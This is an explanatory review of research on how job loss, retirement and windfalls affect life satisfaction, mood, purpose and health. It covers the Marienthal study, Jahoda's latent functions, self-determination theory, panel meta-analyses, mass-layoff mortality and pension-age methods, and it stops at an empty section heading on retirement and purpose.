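# Losing necessary work: the evidence on wellbeing and what it implies for helpful AI

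## What losing necessary work means and how wellbeing is measured

Necessary work is work that a person must do, either because their income depends on it or because nobody and nothing else would do it. Paid jobs are the usual example, but cooking for one's children also counts. Since the 1930s, psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied how people fare when they lose a paid job, retire, or come into enough money to live without one. This research is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because machines able to do most necessary work would put whole populations in a situation that only some people have faced so far.

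Suppose machines did the necessary work, such as growing food, driving buses and keeping accounts, and every household received an income it could live on. Scholars start from opposite presumptions about whether people would be better or worse off than they are today. Basic economic models treat the wage as compensation for the unpleasantness of working, as the economist Ioana Marinescu points out in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, a reply to a fellow economist's essay on AI and wellbeing. If that were the whole story, people would gain from being paid without working. The psychologist Marie Jahoda held that a job supplies things people need and rarely find elsewhere, so losing one does harm beyond the lost pay. No such society exists, so researchers can only observe people who stop working in today's societies and ask how much of their experience would carry over.

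### What ends when a job ends

When a bus driver's depot closes, the driver loses an income and the obligation to turn up at five in the morning, which gave the week its structure. The driver also loses a role that other people recognize and the daily use of a difficult skill they have mastered. These losses happen at the same time, so a researcher who finds the driver unhappy the following spring cannot tell which of the four is responsible.

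These losses can occur separately. A driver who retires on a generous pension keeps most of the income but loses the other things the job provided. A driver who wins the lottery and keeps driving loses only the obligation to work. A driver who supervises a self-driving bus keeps the wage, the shifts and the uniform but loses the practice of driving, which is roughly what happens when AI is introduced into a job without eliminating it.

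Three cases have attracted most of the research, and they differ in ways that help to pull the losses apart.

| Case | Does income fall? | Does the person choose it? | Does society approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joblessness | Yes, often steeply | No | No; others expect the person to look for work |
| Retirement | Usually in part, since a pension replaces some of the wage | Sometimes; the law, an employer or bad health may decide | Yes |
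| Windfall (a lottery win, or regular cash with no duty to work) | No, it rises | Yes; the person can keep the job | Opinions divide |

People who warn about automation usually have unemployment in mind, but unemployment brings poverty and disgrace as well as free time. Retirement also ends the job, with much less poverty or disgrace. A windfall removes the need to work but leaves the job available, so nobody who stops has to feel rejected.

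A society in which AI did the necessary work and everyone had enough would match none of these rows. Income would hold up, as after a windfall, but few people would have chosen the change, as with joblessness. The last column has no obvious entry, because approval or disapproval of people who do not work has always come from a majority who do. All three cases are limited as evidence here, because the person who stops working usually does so among neighbours and institutions that carry on as before.

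### Four outcomes

Four meanings of "better off" recur in this research. The best known is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes model questions for national statistics offices. Its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) includes the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied").

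Day-to-day mood is how people feel from moment to moment. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks, "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" and asks separately about feeling anxious.

Sense of purpose is the feeling that one's life has aims and direction. Psychologists measure it with long questionnaires. Official surveys use a shorter measure, which asks how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". The OECD warns survey designers to avoid any context that would make people think about their achievements in one area, such as work.

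Health is the broadest of the four. Surveyors may ask "How satisfied are you with your health?", have people rate their pain over the past week, or use screening questionnaires for mental illness, which typically cover the past two or four weeks. Researchers can also use hospital and death records, which do not depend on anyone's mood on the day of the interview.

These outcomes can move in different directions because they involve different mental processes. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) describes life satisfaction as a reflective assessment and mood as feelings at a particular time. Six months after the closure, our bus driver may sleep until eight and feel less tired and less stressed on an ordinary Tuesday than on any working day. But when asked about life as a whole, the driver may think of where they expected to be at fifty and answer 5. Someone nursing a dying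 parent may have miserable days without doubting that they are worthwhile. The OECD also advises statisticians to measure pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, since a person can feel both strongly within 24 hours. The ONS likewise tells analysts not to combine its four questions into a single score. Economists, including Marinescu, often write "happiness" when they mean life satisfaction, whereas the British question about happiness is about yesterday.

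The way surveyors ask also affects the answers. People respond more positively by telephone than face to face, according to the ONS, and its staff ask the wellbeing questions early in the interview so that later questions, such as those on employment, don't influence the answers. This matters here because someone who has just told an interviewer that they have no job is unlikely to rate their life neutrally. Questions about yesterday's mood are also unreliable in small samples, because any one person's yesterday may have been unusual. The OECD considers its mood questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, so asking a few hundred lottery winners a single question about yesterday would reveal little.

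### Marienthal and Jahoda's theory of employment

Much of the idea that a job gives people more than pay comes from a study of Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement south-east of Vienna that depended on a textile mill until it closed in 1929–30. According to *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, a Viennese research team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied the community from November 1931 to May 1932, and Marie Jahoda wrote the main text of the resulting book, published in 1933. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested Marienthal to settle an argument over whether long unemployment made workers revolutionary or apathetic, Nathan Marcus explains in *Austria*. The historian Charles Clavey (2019) argues that later readers largely overlooked these political origins.

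The methods were inventive but alarming by present standards. Lazarsfeld (1932) explained in *An unemployed village* that field workers could not appear as reporters, so they handed out clothing, ran sewing and gymnastics classes, and joined local political groups. Later they offered the sewing class only to women who promised to hand over their household accounts. When they suspected a mother of making her family's meals look worse than they were, they had the doctor reproach her for ill-treating her children, then compared her protests with what she had written down.

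In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found apathy. Loans from the free library had fallen by half, though people had more time to read. The researchers called the men's unlimited leisure "a tragic gift". Of a hundred men, 88 wore no watch. When asked to record what they had done in each hour of the day, the men entered five-minute errands against whole hours or could recall nothing, and one wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." The team also counted how often passers-by stopped on the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped three times or more, compared with 3 of 32 women.

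The difference between men and women is directly relevant to what necessary work means. Women without wages still had households to run, and in Jahoda and colleagues' account this filled their day. They had lost their pay but still had work that nobody else would do, while most of the men had lost both. The contrast is only suggestive, because men and women in 1931 led different lives in many other ways.

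Poverty makes the Marienthal study hard to interpret. People there lived on about one schilling a day, and half of all suppers consisted of coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld sorted the inhabitants into the unbroken (14%), the resigned (47%) and the broken (39%), whose average monthly incomes were 34, 30 and 23 schillings respectively. Morale fell with income, as we would expect if poverty caused much of the harm we might otherwise attribute to not working. Jahoda and colleagues also pointed out that sixty people had already emigrated, so the researchers met the less energetic ones who stayed. Forty years later, in a foreword to the American edition, Lazarsfeld conceded that the team had never stated how it sampled people and had built its categories by intuition. The study is a very good source of hypotheses, but it could not test them.

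Jahoda turned the hypotheses into a theory around 1980. She borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Robert Merton between the manifest functions of an institution, which are obvious and intended, and its latent functions, which are unintended. The manifest function of employment is to earn a living. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, the first published pooled test of the theory, set out the five latent functions as follows:

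- Time structure: a job imposes a rhythm on the day, the week and the year. People in modern societies have lived by such rhythms since kindergarten and, in Jahoda's view, cannot easily make their own when the outside one breaks down.
- Social contact: almost any job brings regular dealings with people beyond the family.
- Collective purpose: workers take part in something larger than themselves and can feel useful to others.
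- Status: having a job, nearly any job, earns more respect than being unemployed.
- Activity: an employer sets goals, and goals get people moving who would otherwise tend to idleness.

People take jobs for the wage and get these other benefits as a by-product. The theory therefore implies that a scheme providing income without work may leave people without these benefits, because nobody has to turn up. Jahoda accepted that hobbies and voluntary work supply some of the same things, but thought they could not usually replace employment completely.

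That last step is open to doubt. Paul and colleagues point out that low scores on the five dimensions might be specific to unemployment, with its stigma, and have little to do with simply not having a job. Comparing the unemployed with the employed cannot settle the question. Pensioners, students and homemakers can help, because they also have no employer but are not stigmatized for it. They should also lack the latent functions if Jahoda was right, but not if stigma explains the low scores.

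### Self-determination theory and the meaning of autonomy

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began from a more hopeful view of people. Their self-determination theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the experience of acting by choice and for reasons one endorses. Competence is the experience of being effective and growing in skill. Relatedness is closeness to other people. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) compare these needs to a plant's need for water. A plant flourishes with water and withers without it, whatever anyone believes. They claim the same is true of people and each of the three needs, and add that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another.

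Their example is a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. He would not enjoy it if somebody forced him to play or if the piece were too hard for him. He does not play in order to feel autonomous or competent, but he needs to feel both to enjoy playing. His motivation is intrinsic, which means he does something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable.

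Jahoda thought that people drift unless outside goals push them, whereas Deci and Ryan think people are naturally active and need no pushing as long as their surroundings let them satisfy the three needs. Their view is still compatible with what the researchers saw in Marienthal. Deci and Ryan observe that a hungry person thinks about food more and more, but people whose psychological needs go unmet often adapt by becoming helpless or no longer seeking satisfaction directly. This is close to what Lazarsfeld had described in the village as a narrowing of wants. The two theories suggest different remedies. Anyone who follows Jahoda will want an institution that makes people turn up, but on Deci and Ryan's view compulsion is at best irrelevant and may do harm.

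Autonomy means endorsing what one does, whereas independence means not relying on others. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, note that people can be autonomously dependent on a partner, relying on them willingly. A freelancer who accepts every commission for fear of missing the rent is independent but has little autonomy, while a pensioner who lives entirely on state support may have a great deal. Someone who hands their tax return to an AI system because they would rather be in the garden has become more dependent, but may be acting quite autonomously. Competence is a separate matter, since they may well forget how to do a tax return.

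Work can be both necessary and autonomous. Ryan and Deci rank the reasons for doing something that is not enjoyable in itself by how far the person has made them their own. The lowest is external regulation, which means acting for a reward or to escape punishment. The next is acting to avoid guilt or win approval, where the pressure is internal. Higher still is acting because one regards the action as worthwhile, and the highest is acting because it also fits with everything else one values. Most behaviour has several motives. A nurse who could not pay the mortgage without the job, and who also believes in the job, works from necessity and with considerable autonomy. Without the necessity, the nurse would still have a reason to work. A colleague who worked only to pay the mortgage would not, unless they found another reason.

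### Comparing people with their earlier selves

The Marienthal team arrived after the mill had closed, so they had no earlier interviews to compare with their own. Modern researchers often do, thanks to panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly over years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with jobs rate their lives 7.5 on average and unemployed people 6.0. Unemployment may not explain the whole 1.5-point gap, because people who lose their jobs may have been less satisfied or less healthy to begin with. In a panel, researchers can check how the same unemployed people answered two years earlier, when they were all in work. If their average was 7.0 then, it has fallen by 1.0. If the average among people who kept their jobs slipped from 7.6 to 7.5 over the same two years, researchers subtract that 0.1 and estimate that unemployment lowered life ratings by 0.9 points, with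 the other 0.6 points of the gap already there before the job losses.

Other studies use scales that run from 1 to 7, or depression questionnaires with dozens of points, and 0.9 on one of these does not mean what it means on another. Researchers therefore often express effects in standard deviations (SDs). The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores in a group, and the conversion is a division:

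effect in SDs = difference in average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If life satisfaction in our example has an SD of 2 points, a fall of 0.9 points is 0.45 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size takes someone from the middle of the ranking to about a third of the way up from the bottom. A fall of 0.1 SD would take them from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, which they might not notice. The same 0.9 points would be 0.6 SD in a population with an SD of 1.5, so a larger figure may only mean that people there are more alike. The figure is also an average, so a fall of 0.2 SD can mean that everyone lost a little, or that one person in ten lost 2 SDs and the rest lost nothing.

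Comparing the same people before and after they lose work removes the influence of stable factors such as temperament and upbringing, but not of anything else that changes at the same time. If an illness led to both a person's dismissal and their unhappiness, panel data can make it look as though the dismissal caused the unhappiness. The choice of the "before" year also matters. Workers often see a layoff coming, so a baseline from their anxious last months in the job will make the fall in wellbeing look smaller than it was. For these reasons, the most persuasive studies combine repeated measurement with a cause outside the person's own life, such as a plant closure that dismisses healthy and sick workers alike, a pension age set by law for everyone, or a lottery draw.

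## Panel studies of people who lose their jobs

Unemployed people report more distress and less satisfaction with life than employed people in almost every survey that compares the two groups. One meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), cited in *Factors associated with differences in perceived health among German long-term unemployed*, found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people. Researchers still disagree about how much of that difference comes from losing the job, and panel studies are the main way to find out.

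### The size of the harm

Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, pooled 38 studies that followed working-age adults over time. Unemployed people had 0.19 SD more symptoms of depression, anxiety and distress than people in regular work (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.30). On a bell curve, that difference would move someone from the middle of the mental health ranking to about the 42nd percentile. Symptoms eased when people found work again, by 0.19 SD compared with their own earlier symptoms and by 0.27 SD after also subtracting the change in a comparison group.

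Sterud and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as low. In the grading system they used, evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low rating, and research on job loss is observational because nobody can assign people at random to lose their jobs. About 89% of the variation in the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the figure of 0.19 is an average of effects that vary a lot.

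*The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier study that pooled 46 samples from rich countries. Unemployed people scored 0.32 SD lower on all wellbeing measures combined, 0.25 SD lower on life satisfaction and 0.22 SD lower on mental health. The mental health figure is close to that of Sterud and colleagues, but the two teams searched much the same literature, so we shouldn't count this as independent confirmation. The gap also varies widely here, and the team estimates that its true size in most populations of this kind is between 0 and 0.69 SD.

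Comparisons of employed and unemployed people at a single point in time give much larger estimates. Gedikli and colleagues report that a 2009 meta-analysis by the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found a gap in distress of 0.54 SD between the two groups, but a change of only 0.19 SD among people who moved from work into unemployment. So less than half of the gap appears when people lose their jobs. Some of it was there before, and some may develop later, because long spells of unemployment seem to do more harm. For people out of work for more than a year or two, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap of 0.76 SD, or 0.53 SD when they excluded figures converted from regression results. But the people who were struggling most to begin with may also take longest to find work, which could account for part of this gap.

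### When poor wellbeing comes first

Some people lose a job partly because they were already unhappy. To see how often this happens, researchers measure wellbeing and employment at two points in time. They then test whether earlier wellbeing predicts later unemployment, adjusting for earlier unemployment, and whether earlier unemployment predicts later wellbeing, adjusting for earlier wellbeing.

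Gedikli and colleagues found that the relationship between unemployment and wellbeing runs in both directions. Low wellbeing predicted later unemployment with a correlation of 0.13, and unemployment predicted later low wellbeing with a correlation of 0.11. Both correlations are weak and come from a handful of samples with different gaps between interviews. *Mental health affects future employment as job loss affects mental health* (Olesen, Butterworth and colleagues, 2013) tested both directions together using nine waves of an Australian panel. *Trajectories of Antidepressant Medication before and after the Onset of Unemployment* cites an Australian analysis of this type, which found that mental illness predicted unemployment more strongly than unemployment predicted mental illness. People may therefore get caught in a loop where distress makes it harder to find a job and the failed search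 adds to the distress.

Studies of plant closures avoid this problem. *Unemployment and health* (2023), another meta-analysis, reports smaller effects on health in studies that deal with reverse causation. It also reports publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, in studies using some of these stricter designs, so their estimates may still be a little too high.

### Before, during and after a spell

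The harm often starts before the job ends. In *Life satisfaction and unemployment*, Longhi, Nandi and colleagues (2023) followed people in Britain through yearly interviews between 2009 and early 2020. About 2,000 of these people went from a paid job into unemployment. The team compared each person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, with its level four or more years before the job loss, and used people who never became unemployed as a control group. The table gives the results for the white British and Irish majority, adjusted for household income and health.

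| Interview | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One year before unemployment | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| First interview while unemployed | −0.50 | −0.23 |
| One year later | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| Two years later | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| Three years later | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| Four or more years later | −0.12 | −0.08 |

For women, only the drop at the first interview is statistically significant. Men were already less satisfied a year before they lost their jobs and had not fully recovered three years afterwards. Men from ethnic minorities showed a smaller drop (0.23 points) that was gone a year later, and women from ethnic minorities showed no clear drop, though each of these two groups had fewer than 300 cases.

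Yearly interviews are too far apart to show what happens around the last day of work, but a German study collected data monthly. Employees there who expect to lose their job must register as jobseekers three months ahead, or lose some benefit. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, used the register to recruit 1,540 people while they were still in work. Every month, participants answered questions about their lives in a smartphone app, and on one day they also reported how they felt at six random moments.

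The most informative comparison concerns people whose employers were closing a plant or laying off many workers at once. Of these, 95 became unemployed between the first and second month of the study, while 166 stayed in work, either because they kept their job or because they went straight to another. Life satisfaction fell by 4.7 more points out of 100 among those who became unemployed, or about half a point on the usual scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with household income fell by 7.8 points. People who had registered for other reasons, such as an individual dismissal, showed a smaller immediate drop in life satisfaction (2.4 points) that could be due to chance.

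Because this baseline was taken just before an expected layoff, it understates the full harm of losing a job. Lawes and colleagues chose it to isolate the effect of entering unemployment from the effect of dreading it. But *Trajectories of Antidepressant Medication before and after the Onset of Unemployment* cites a study of prescriptions in Norway in which the largest effect appeared while people were anticipating the job loss. The German panel is also limited by low participation. Fewer than 4% of the people invited began the entry survey, and those who did may cope better or worse than the rest.

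In the German data, people did not get used to being unemployed, at least within the first few months. Among people from closing or shrinking firms, life satisfaction stayed down for as long as they were out of work. Much of the recovery in the British table comes from people who found jobs, rather than from people adapting to unemployment. Longhi and colleagues separated those who had found a job by the next interview, a year later, from those who were still unemployed. Among men for whom work was an important part of their identity, those still unemployed were 0.92 points down when they became unemployed and 1.16 points down a year later. Those who had found a job went from 0.56 points down to 0.35.

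### Scars that last into retirement

Finding another job does not always restore people's wellbeing to its earlier level. Economists call the remaining shortfall a scar. Most researchers have looked for it within a few years of the unemployment, and they do not all agree that it exists. Clark and Lepinteur (2024), in *I Can't Forget about U*, looked for it among 47,795 retired people over 65 in 29 countries, most of them in Europe. The survey covered their whole working lives and recorded every spell of unemployment that lasted six months or more. About 6% of the interviews were with people who had experienced at least one such spell.

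Clark and Lepinteur measured quality of life with twelve questions, such as how often people look forward to each day or feel left out of things. Retirees who had ever been unemployed scored 0.16 SD lower than those who had not, after allowing for childhood health, ability in mathematics at age ten, schooling and parents' occupation. The gap was 0.06 SD after one spell of unemployment and 0.19 SD after three or more. It was slightly larger for unemployment between ages 30 and 50 than for unemployment after 50, so it did not simply fade with time. It shrank by about 44% once people had been retired for more than five years.

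These people were never interviewed before they became unemployed, so Clark and Lepinteur could not compare their scores before and after, and a gloomy temperament could have produced both the unemployment and the low score. They therefore replaced each person's own history with the unemployment of people of the same country, sex and education, born within two years of that person. Temperament should not affect that figure, and the estimated scar grew to 0.29 SD. The method assumes that high unemployment in a group lowers its members' scores only through their own unemployment, which is doubtful because a bad labour market also holds down the wages of people who keep their jobs.

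What happens when unemployed people reach pension age, and officially stop being unemployed, is a separate question for the research on retirement.

### How much of the loss is money

Losing a wage would hurt even if nobody minded being idle. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann proposed a way to separate the two in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), using a panel of working-age men in Germany. Their approach amounts to fitting an equation of this kind:

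life satisfaction = a + b × (1 if unemployed, 0 if not) + c × log(household income)

Each person has their own value of a, which accounts for temperament and anything else about them that stays the same, so the equation uses only changes within each person's life. The coefficient c measures the effect of income, and b measures the effect of unemployment when income does not change. As an invented example, suppose b is −0.9 and c is 0.3. If a man's household income halves when he loses his job, the drop in income contributes 0.3 × log(0.5), or about −0.2 points. His total loss is 1.1 points, and less than a fifth of it comes from lower income. In the Winkelmanns' data too, the part of the loss that did not come from lower income was much larger than the part that did.

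Many later studies also account for income. The drops that Longhi and colleagues report are net of income. When Clark and Lepinteur controlled for income, chronic illness, household size and having a partner, the scar among retirees shrank only from 0.16 to 0.14 SD. The published version, *I can't forget about U* (*Economica*, 2025), concludes that lower retirement income does not explain the scar.

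We should treat the small share for money as a lower limit, though. Errors in how surveys measure income bias c towards zero, so b includes part of the effect of income. This year's income also leaves out savings, debts and expected future pay. A man living on redundancy money may have the same income as last year and still worry about the mortgage. Taken literally, the invented numbers above imply that his income would have to rise twentyfold to make up for being unemployed, which suggests that the equation understates the effect of money. A much better test would be to give some people paid work and others the same sum in cash, as one of the trials in a later section did.

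### Testing Jahoda's five functions

If money does not account for most of the loss, Jahoda's five latent functions are the obvious candidates to explain it. Paul and colleagues pooled 106 studies to test whether unemployed people lack these functions and whether the lack goes with poorer mental health. They also compared employed people with students, homemakers and pensioners, who do not face the stigma of unemployment. The last column gives each function's weight in a regression. This is the difference in mental health, in SDs, between people who are 1 SD apart on that function but equal on all the others.

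| What the job provides | Gap between employed and unemployed (SD) | Gap between employed and students, homemakers and pensioners (SD) | Weight in predicting mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Financial situation | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

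In the second column the gaps for activity, social contact and money could be due to chance.

Unemployed people lacked all five functions, as Jahoda expected, and status most of all. But other people without jobs have nearly as much status as employed people. Most of the status loss among unemployed people therefore seems to come from society's disapproval of unemployment rather than from not working. The findings on time structure and collective purpose fit Jahoda's theory better, because students, homemakers and pensioners, taken together, also have less of both.

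Pensioners resemble the unemployed more closely than the combined figures suggest. They reported much less social contact (1.05 SD) and less activity (0.97 SD) than employed people, though they scored only slightly lower on status. Age could explain part of this, since eighty-year-olds go out less whether or not they have had a career. Homemakers did not differ clearly from employed people on any function. Paul and colleagues suggest that modern homemakers are often on leave from a job and still draw status and purpose from it. That may be so, but if every group that does well without a job is counted as still attached to one, it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory.

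The five functions and money explained 19% of the variation in mental health between people. Money had the largest weight, which is hard to reconcile with Jahoda's view that modern welfare states had removed most of the hardship of losing income. To estimate roughly how much each factor might matter, we can multiply the gap between employed and unemployed people on that factor by its weight. The products add up to about 0.45 SD. Money accounts for about 31% of this, status for 26%, time structure for 19% and purpose for 16%, while social contact and activity contribute very little.

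This arithmetic would be a proper explanation only if the weights measured causes, and a cross-sectional study, which looks at people at a single point in time, cannot establish that. Paul and colleagues used only one interview per person, even from panel studies. Depression may make someone's days feel shapeless and make them feel useless to others, in which case poor mental health lowers the score on time structure and purpose, rather than the reverse. The questionnaires may also overlap. Status had a correlation of 0.44 with mental health on one of the two standard sets of questions and 0.17 on the other. One of the sets may partly measure self-esteem, which the team counted as an indicator of mental health. The 19% figure also covers differences between all kinds of people, including between one employed person and another, so it does not describe unemployment in particular.

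Following people over time would give clearer evidence. Paul and colleagues mention one such study, with six waves of interviews, in which unemployed people felt more competent after finding work and their mental health changed accordingly. Competence is one of Deci and Ryan's three needs but is not on Jahoda's list.

### Worse lives, ordinary days

People who lose their jobs rate their lives lower, yet they may feel much the same from hour to hour. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), the economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people in Germany to divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or a bus ride, and rate how they had felt during each. The unemployed were less satisfied with life, but the two groups had the same average mood when each episode was weighted by its length.

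Lawes and colleagues explain that two effects cancelled out. Unemployed people felt sadder than employed people while doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on pleasant activities because they did not have to work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an employed woman spends eight waking hours at work at a mood of 5 out of 10 and eight at home at a mood of 7, for an average of 6. An unemployed woman who spends all sixteen hours at home at a mood of only 6 has the same average.

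Other research gives good support to part of this explanation. Lawes and colleagues cite a large British study in which people reported their mood by smartphone and were about 8 percentage points less happy at work than when doing other things. Losing a job removes many of those less pleasant hours. Some of the same research also suggests why life ratings fall anyway. When people rate each part of their day, they tend to find work more meaningful than many of the activities they enjoy more. Someone judging life as a whole may count that meaning, along with status and prospects, and give less weight to how pleasant each day feels.

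Another possibility is that the unemployed do feel worse and the diary method misses some of it. Later diary studies did not all agree with Knabe and colleagues. In one, unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain than people in work, but about as happy, stressed and tired. Averaging good and bad feelings into a single score would hide the extra sadness and pain. Studies that ask people to recall the past few weeks tend to find small, lasting rises in sadness. Sterud and colleagues also report extra symptoms of depression and anxiety, which we would not expect if unemployment had no effect on feelings.

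The German monthly panel was a stronger test, because the same people reported their moods before and after losing the job. Life satisfaction fell, but no measure of mood changed by more than chance could explain. The study was small, though. The best estimate for good mood over the past week was a drop of 5.1 points out of 100, larger than the drop in life satisfaction, with a margin of error from a fall of 11.7 to a rise of 1.5. Sense of purpose barely changed, but the study could have missed a change of 5 points in either direction. The panel therefore gives good evidence that life satisfaction falls, but much weaker evidence that mood and purpose are unharmed.

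### Who suffers more

Men's wellbeing usually falls more than women's after job loss. In the samples that reported the sexes separately, Gedikli and colleagues found a gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people of 0.80 SD for men and 0.52 SD for women. Both figures are well above the overall average, so the studies that split their results by sex must have differed from the rest, and the difference between men and women is more informative than either figure. A common explanation, which fits the contrast between the sexes in Marienthal, is that men have fewer respectable roles outside paid work.

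To test this explanation directly, Longhi and colleagues asked people how important their profession was to their sense of identity, and whether they agreed that a husband's job is to earn money while a wife looks after the home. Men who consistently said their profession was important lost 0.79 points of life satisfaction on the seven-point scale when they became unemployed. For men who consistently said it was not, the estimated loss was 0.20 points, too small to rule out chance. If this explanation is right, the harm of losing a job depends on what the job means to the person.

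The results on gender attitudes were the opposite of what Longhi and colleagues had predicted. Men with egalitarian views had a clear loss (0.76 points), while the loss among traditional men was uncertain (0.29). The researchers had expected traditional men to suffer most because such men see themselves as providers. Among women, those with traditional views lost more (0.87 points against 0.29). Longhi and colleagues think money may be the reason, because the traditional women lived in poorer households and only 22% of them had a paid job a year later, compared with 45% of the egalitarian women. The study had few traditional respondents of either sex, so I would not rely much on these differences.

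Unemployment might also hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark tested this on British panel data in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003). According to Longhi and colleagues' summary, he found that unemployment did less damage to people's wellbeing, especially men's, in regions with higher unemployment, and less damage to men whose partners were also unemployed. Clark interprets this to mean that having a job is a social norm, and that breaking it is less shameful when many others do the same.

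This finding suggests that the shame of unemployment would lift if widespread automation meant that most people stopped working. But it has not held up everywhere. *Unemployment and health* reports that the damage to health is greater when unemployment is higher. The sociologists Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps followed people in Germany and Switzerland and found that losing a job hurt as much where regional unemployment was high as where it was low. Gedikli and colleagues compared countries and report a gap of 1.25 SD between unemployed and employed people where the belief that everyone ought to work is strongest, against 0.20 SD elsewhere. But the larger figure appears only when they leave out one very big study. With that study included, the gap is 0.22 SD, about the same as elsewhere.

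High unemployment probably makes an unemployed person less of an exception and the next job harder to find. The second effect can be strong, because much of the misery of unemployment concerns the future. Lawes and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people with good prospects of a new job were more satisfied with their lives than employed people who thought they were likely to lose theirs. In a region with a failing industry, unemployed people have plenty of company but few prospects. Nobody has yet observed a place where joblessness is normal and people have no reason to worry about their income.

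### Deaths after mass layoffs

Unemployed people die younger and are more likely to kill themselves. *Association Between Unemployment and Mental Disorders*, a literature review, reports that young unemployed people attempt suicide three times as often as those with jobs. These comparisons again mix the effects of unemployment with those of earlier illness, so the best evidence comes from workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs.

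The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to official death records up to 2006. Among men who had been with their employer for years, the death rate in the year after a layoff was 50% to 100% higher than expected without the layoff. The excess then fell sharply, but was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. If the excess were permanent, a man laid off at forty would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The absolute increases are smaller than these percentages may suggest, because few men of forty die in any given year. If 3 in 1,000 would have died anyway, a doubling means 3 more deaths per 1,000 men.

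Scandinavian studies have found similar, though not identical, effects. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie examined every workplace closure in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Men who lost their jobs were 44% more likely to die over the next four years, but not after that, and women's overall death rate did not rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in both sexes in the short run. In Denmark, Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen found that plant closures raised men's overall death rate, with more deaths from circulatory disease, suicide and alcohol. Because these studies look at job losses caused by employers closing or shrinking, workers' existing ill health is unlikely to explain the results.

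It is less clear that the absence of work was the cause. Many of the men in Pennsylvania found other jobs, often at much lower pay, so the comparison is between men who kept a good job and men who lost one, whether or not they found another. Sullivan and von Wachter also found that death rates rose more among workers whose earnings fell further. Lost income may therefore matter more for death, the most serious harm on record, than the life satisfaction studies suggest.

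## Retirement studies that use pension ages

Retirement also ends a job, but usually with a pension and without disgrace. Retirees should therefore fare much better than the unemployed if losing work hurts people mainly through poverty and shame, but nearly as badly if it hurts mainly because people need the routine, company and purpose that a job provides.

Retired people report a weaker sense of purpose than people who still work, which seems to support the gloomier prediction. But people who are ill, grieving or losing interest in things tend to retire earlier. If a warehouse worker stops at 59 because of a ruined back, the back may explain both the retirement and the unhappiness at 61. The healthiest people also often work past the usual age, which makes those who stop look worse by comparison. Even a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would mislead if the worker's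 back gave out between two interviews. Researchers therefore look for a cause of retirement that is unrelated to health or state of mind, and the age at which a pension becomes available comes close.

### The pension-age method

Americans can draw a reduced Social Security pension from age 62 and the full pension from an age between 65 and 67, depending on their year of birth. Many stop working when they reach one of these ages. Turning 62 doesn't itself change a person's health, so people just past 62 should resemble people just short of it, except that more of them have retired. If wellbeing jumps at 62, beyond the gradual changes that come with age, retirement is the likely cause.

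Suppose that the share of people who have retired jumps by 17 percentage points at 62, and that the average sense of purpose rises by 0.05 SD at the same age. For 83 people in every 100, the birthday made no difference to their work, because they had already retired or because they carried on. The other 17 must account for the whole rise, so we divide one jump by the other:

effect on those moved to retire = 0.05 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.29 SD

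Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the pension age as the instrument. The division also magnifies errors. If the true rise in purpose could be from 0.01 to 0.09 SD, the effect on the 17 could be from 0.06 to 0.53 SD. These studies therefore need thousands of people and still produce estimates with wide ranges.

The method assumes that reaching the pension age affects wellbeing only by making people retire. This is doubtful for Americans at 65, when they become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov therefore adjust for insurance cover in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2015). A pension may also ease money worries for people who keep working.

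The result applies only to the 17 people who would have worked longer if the pension had not become available, and not to a warehouse worker who had to stop working at 59 or a lawyer who will still be working at 72.

### Sense of purpose after leaving work

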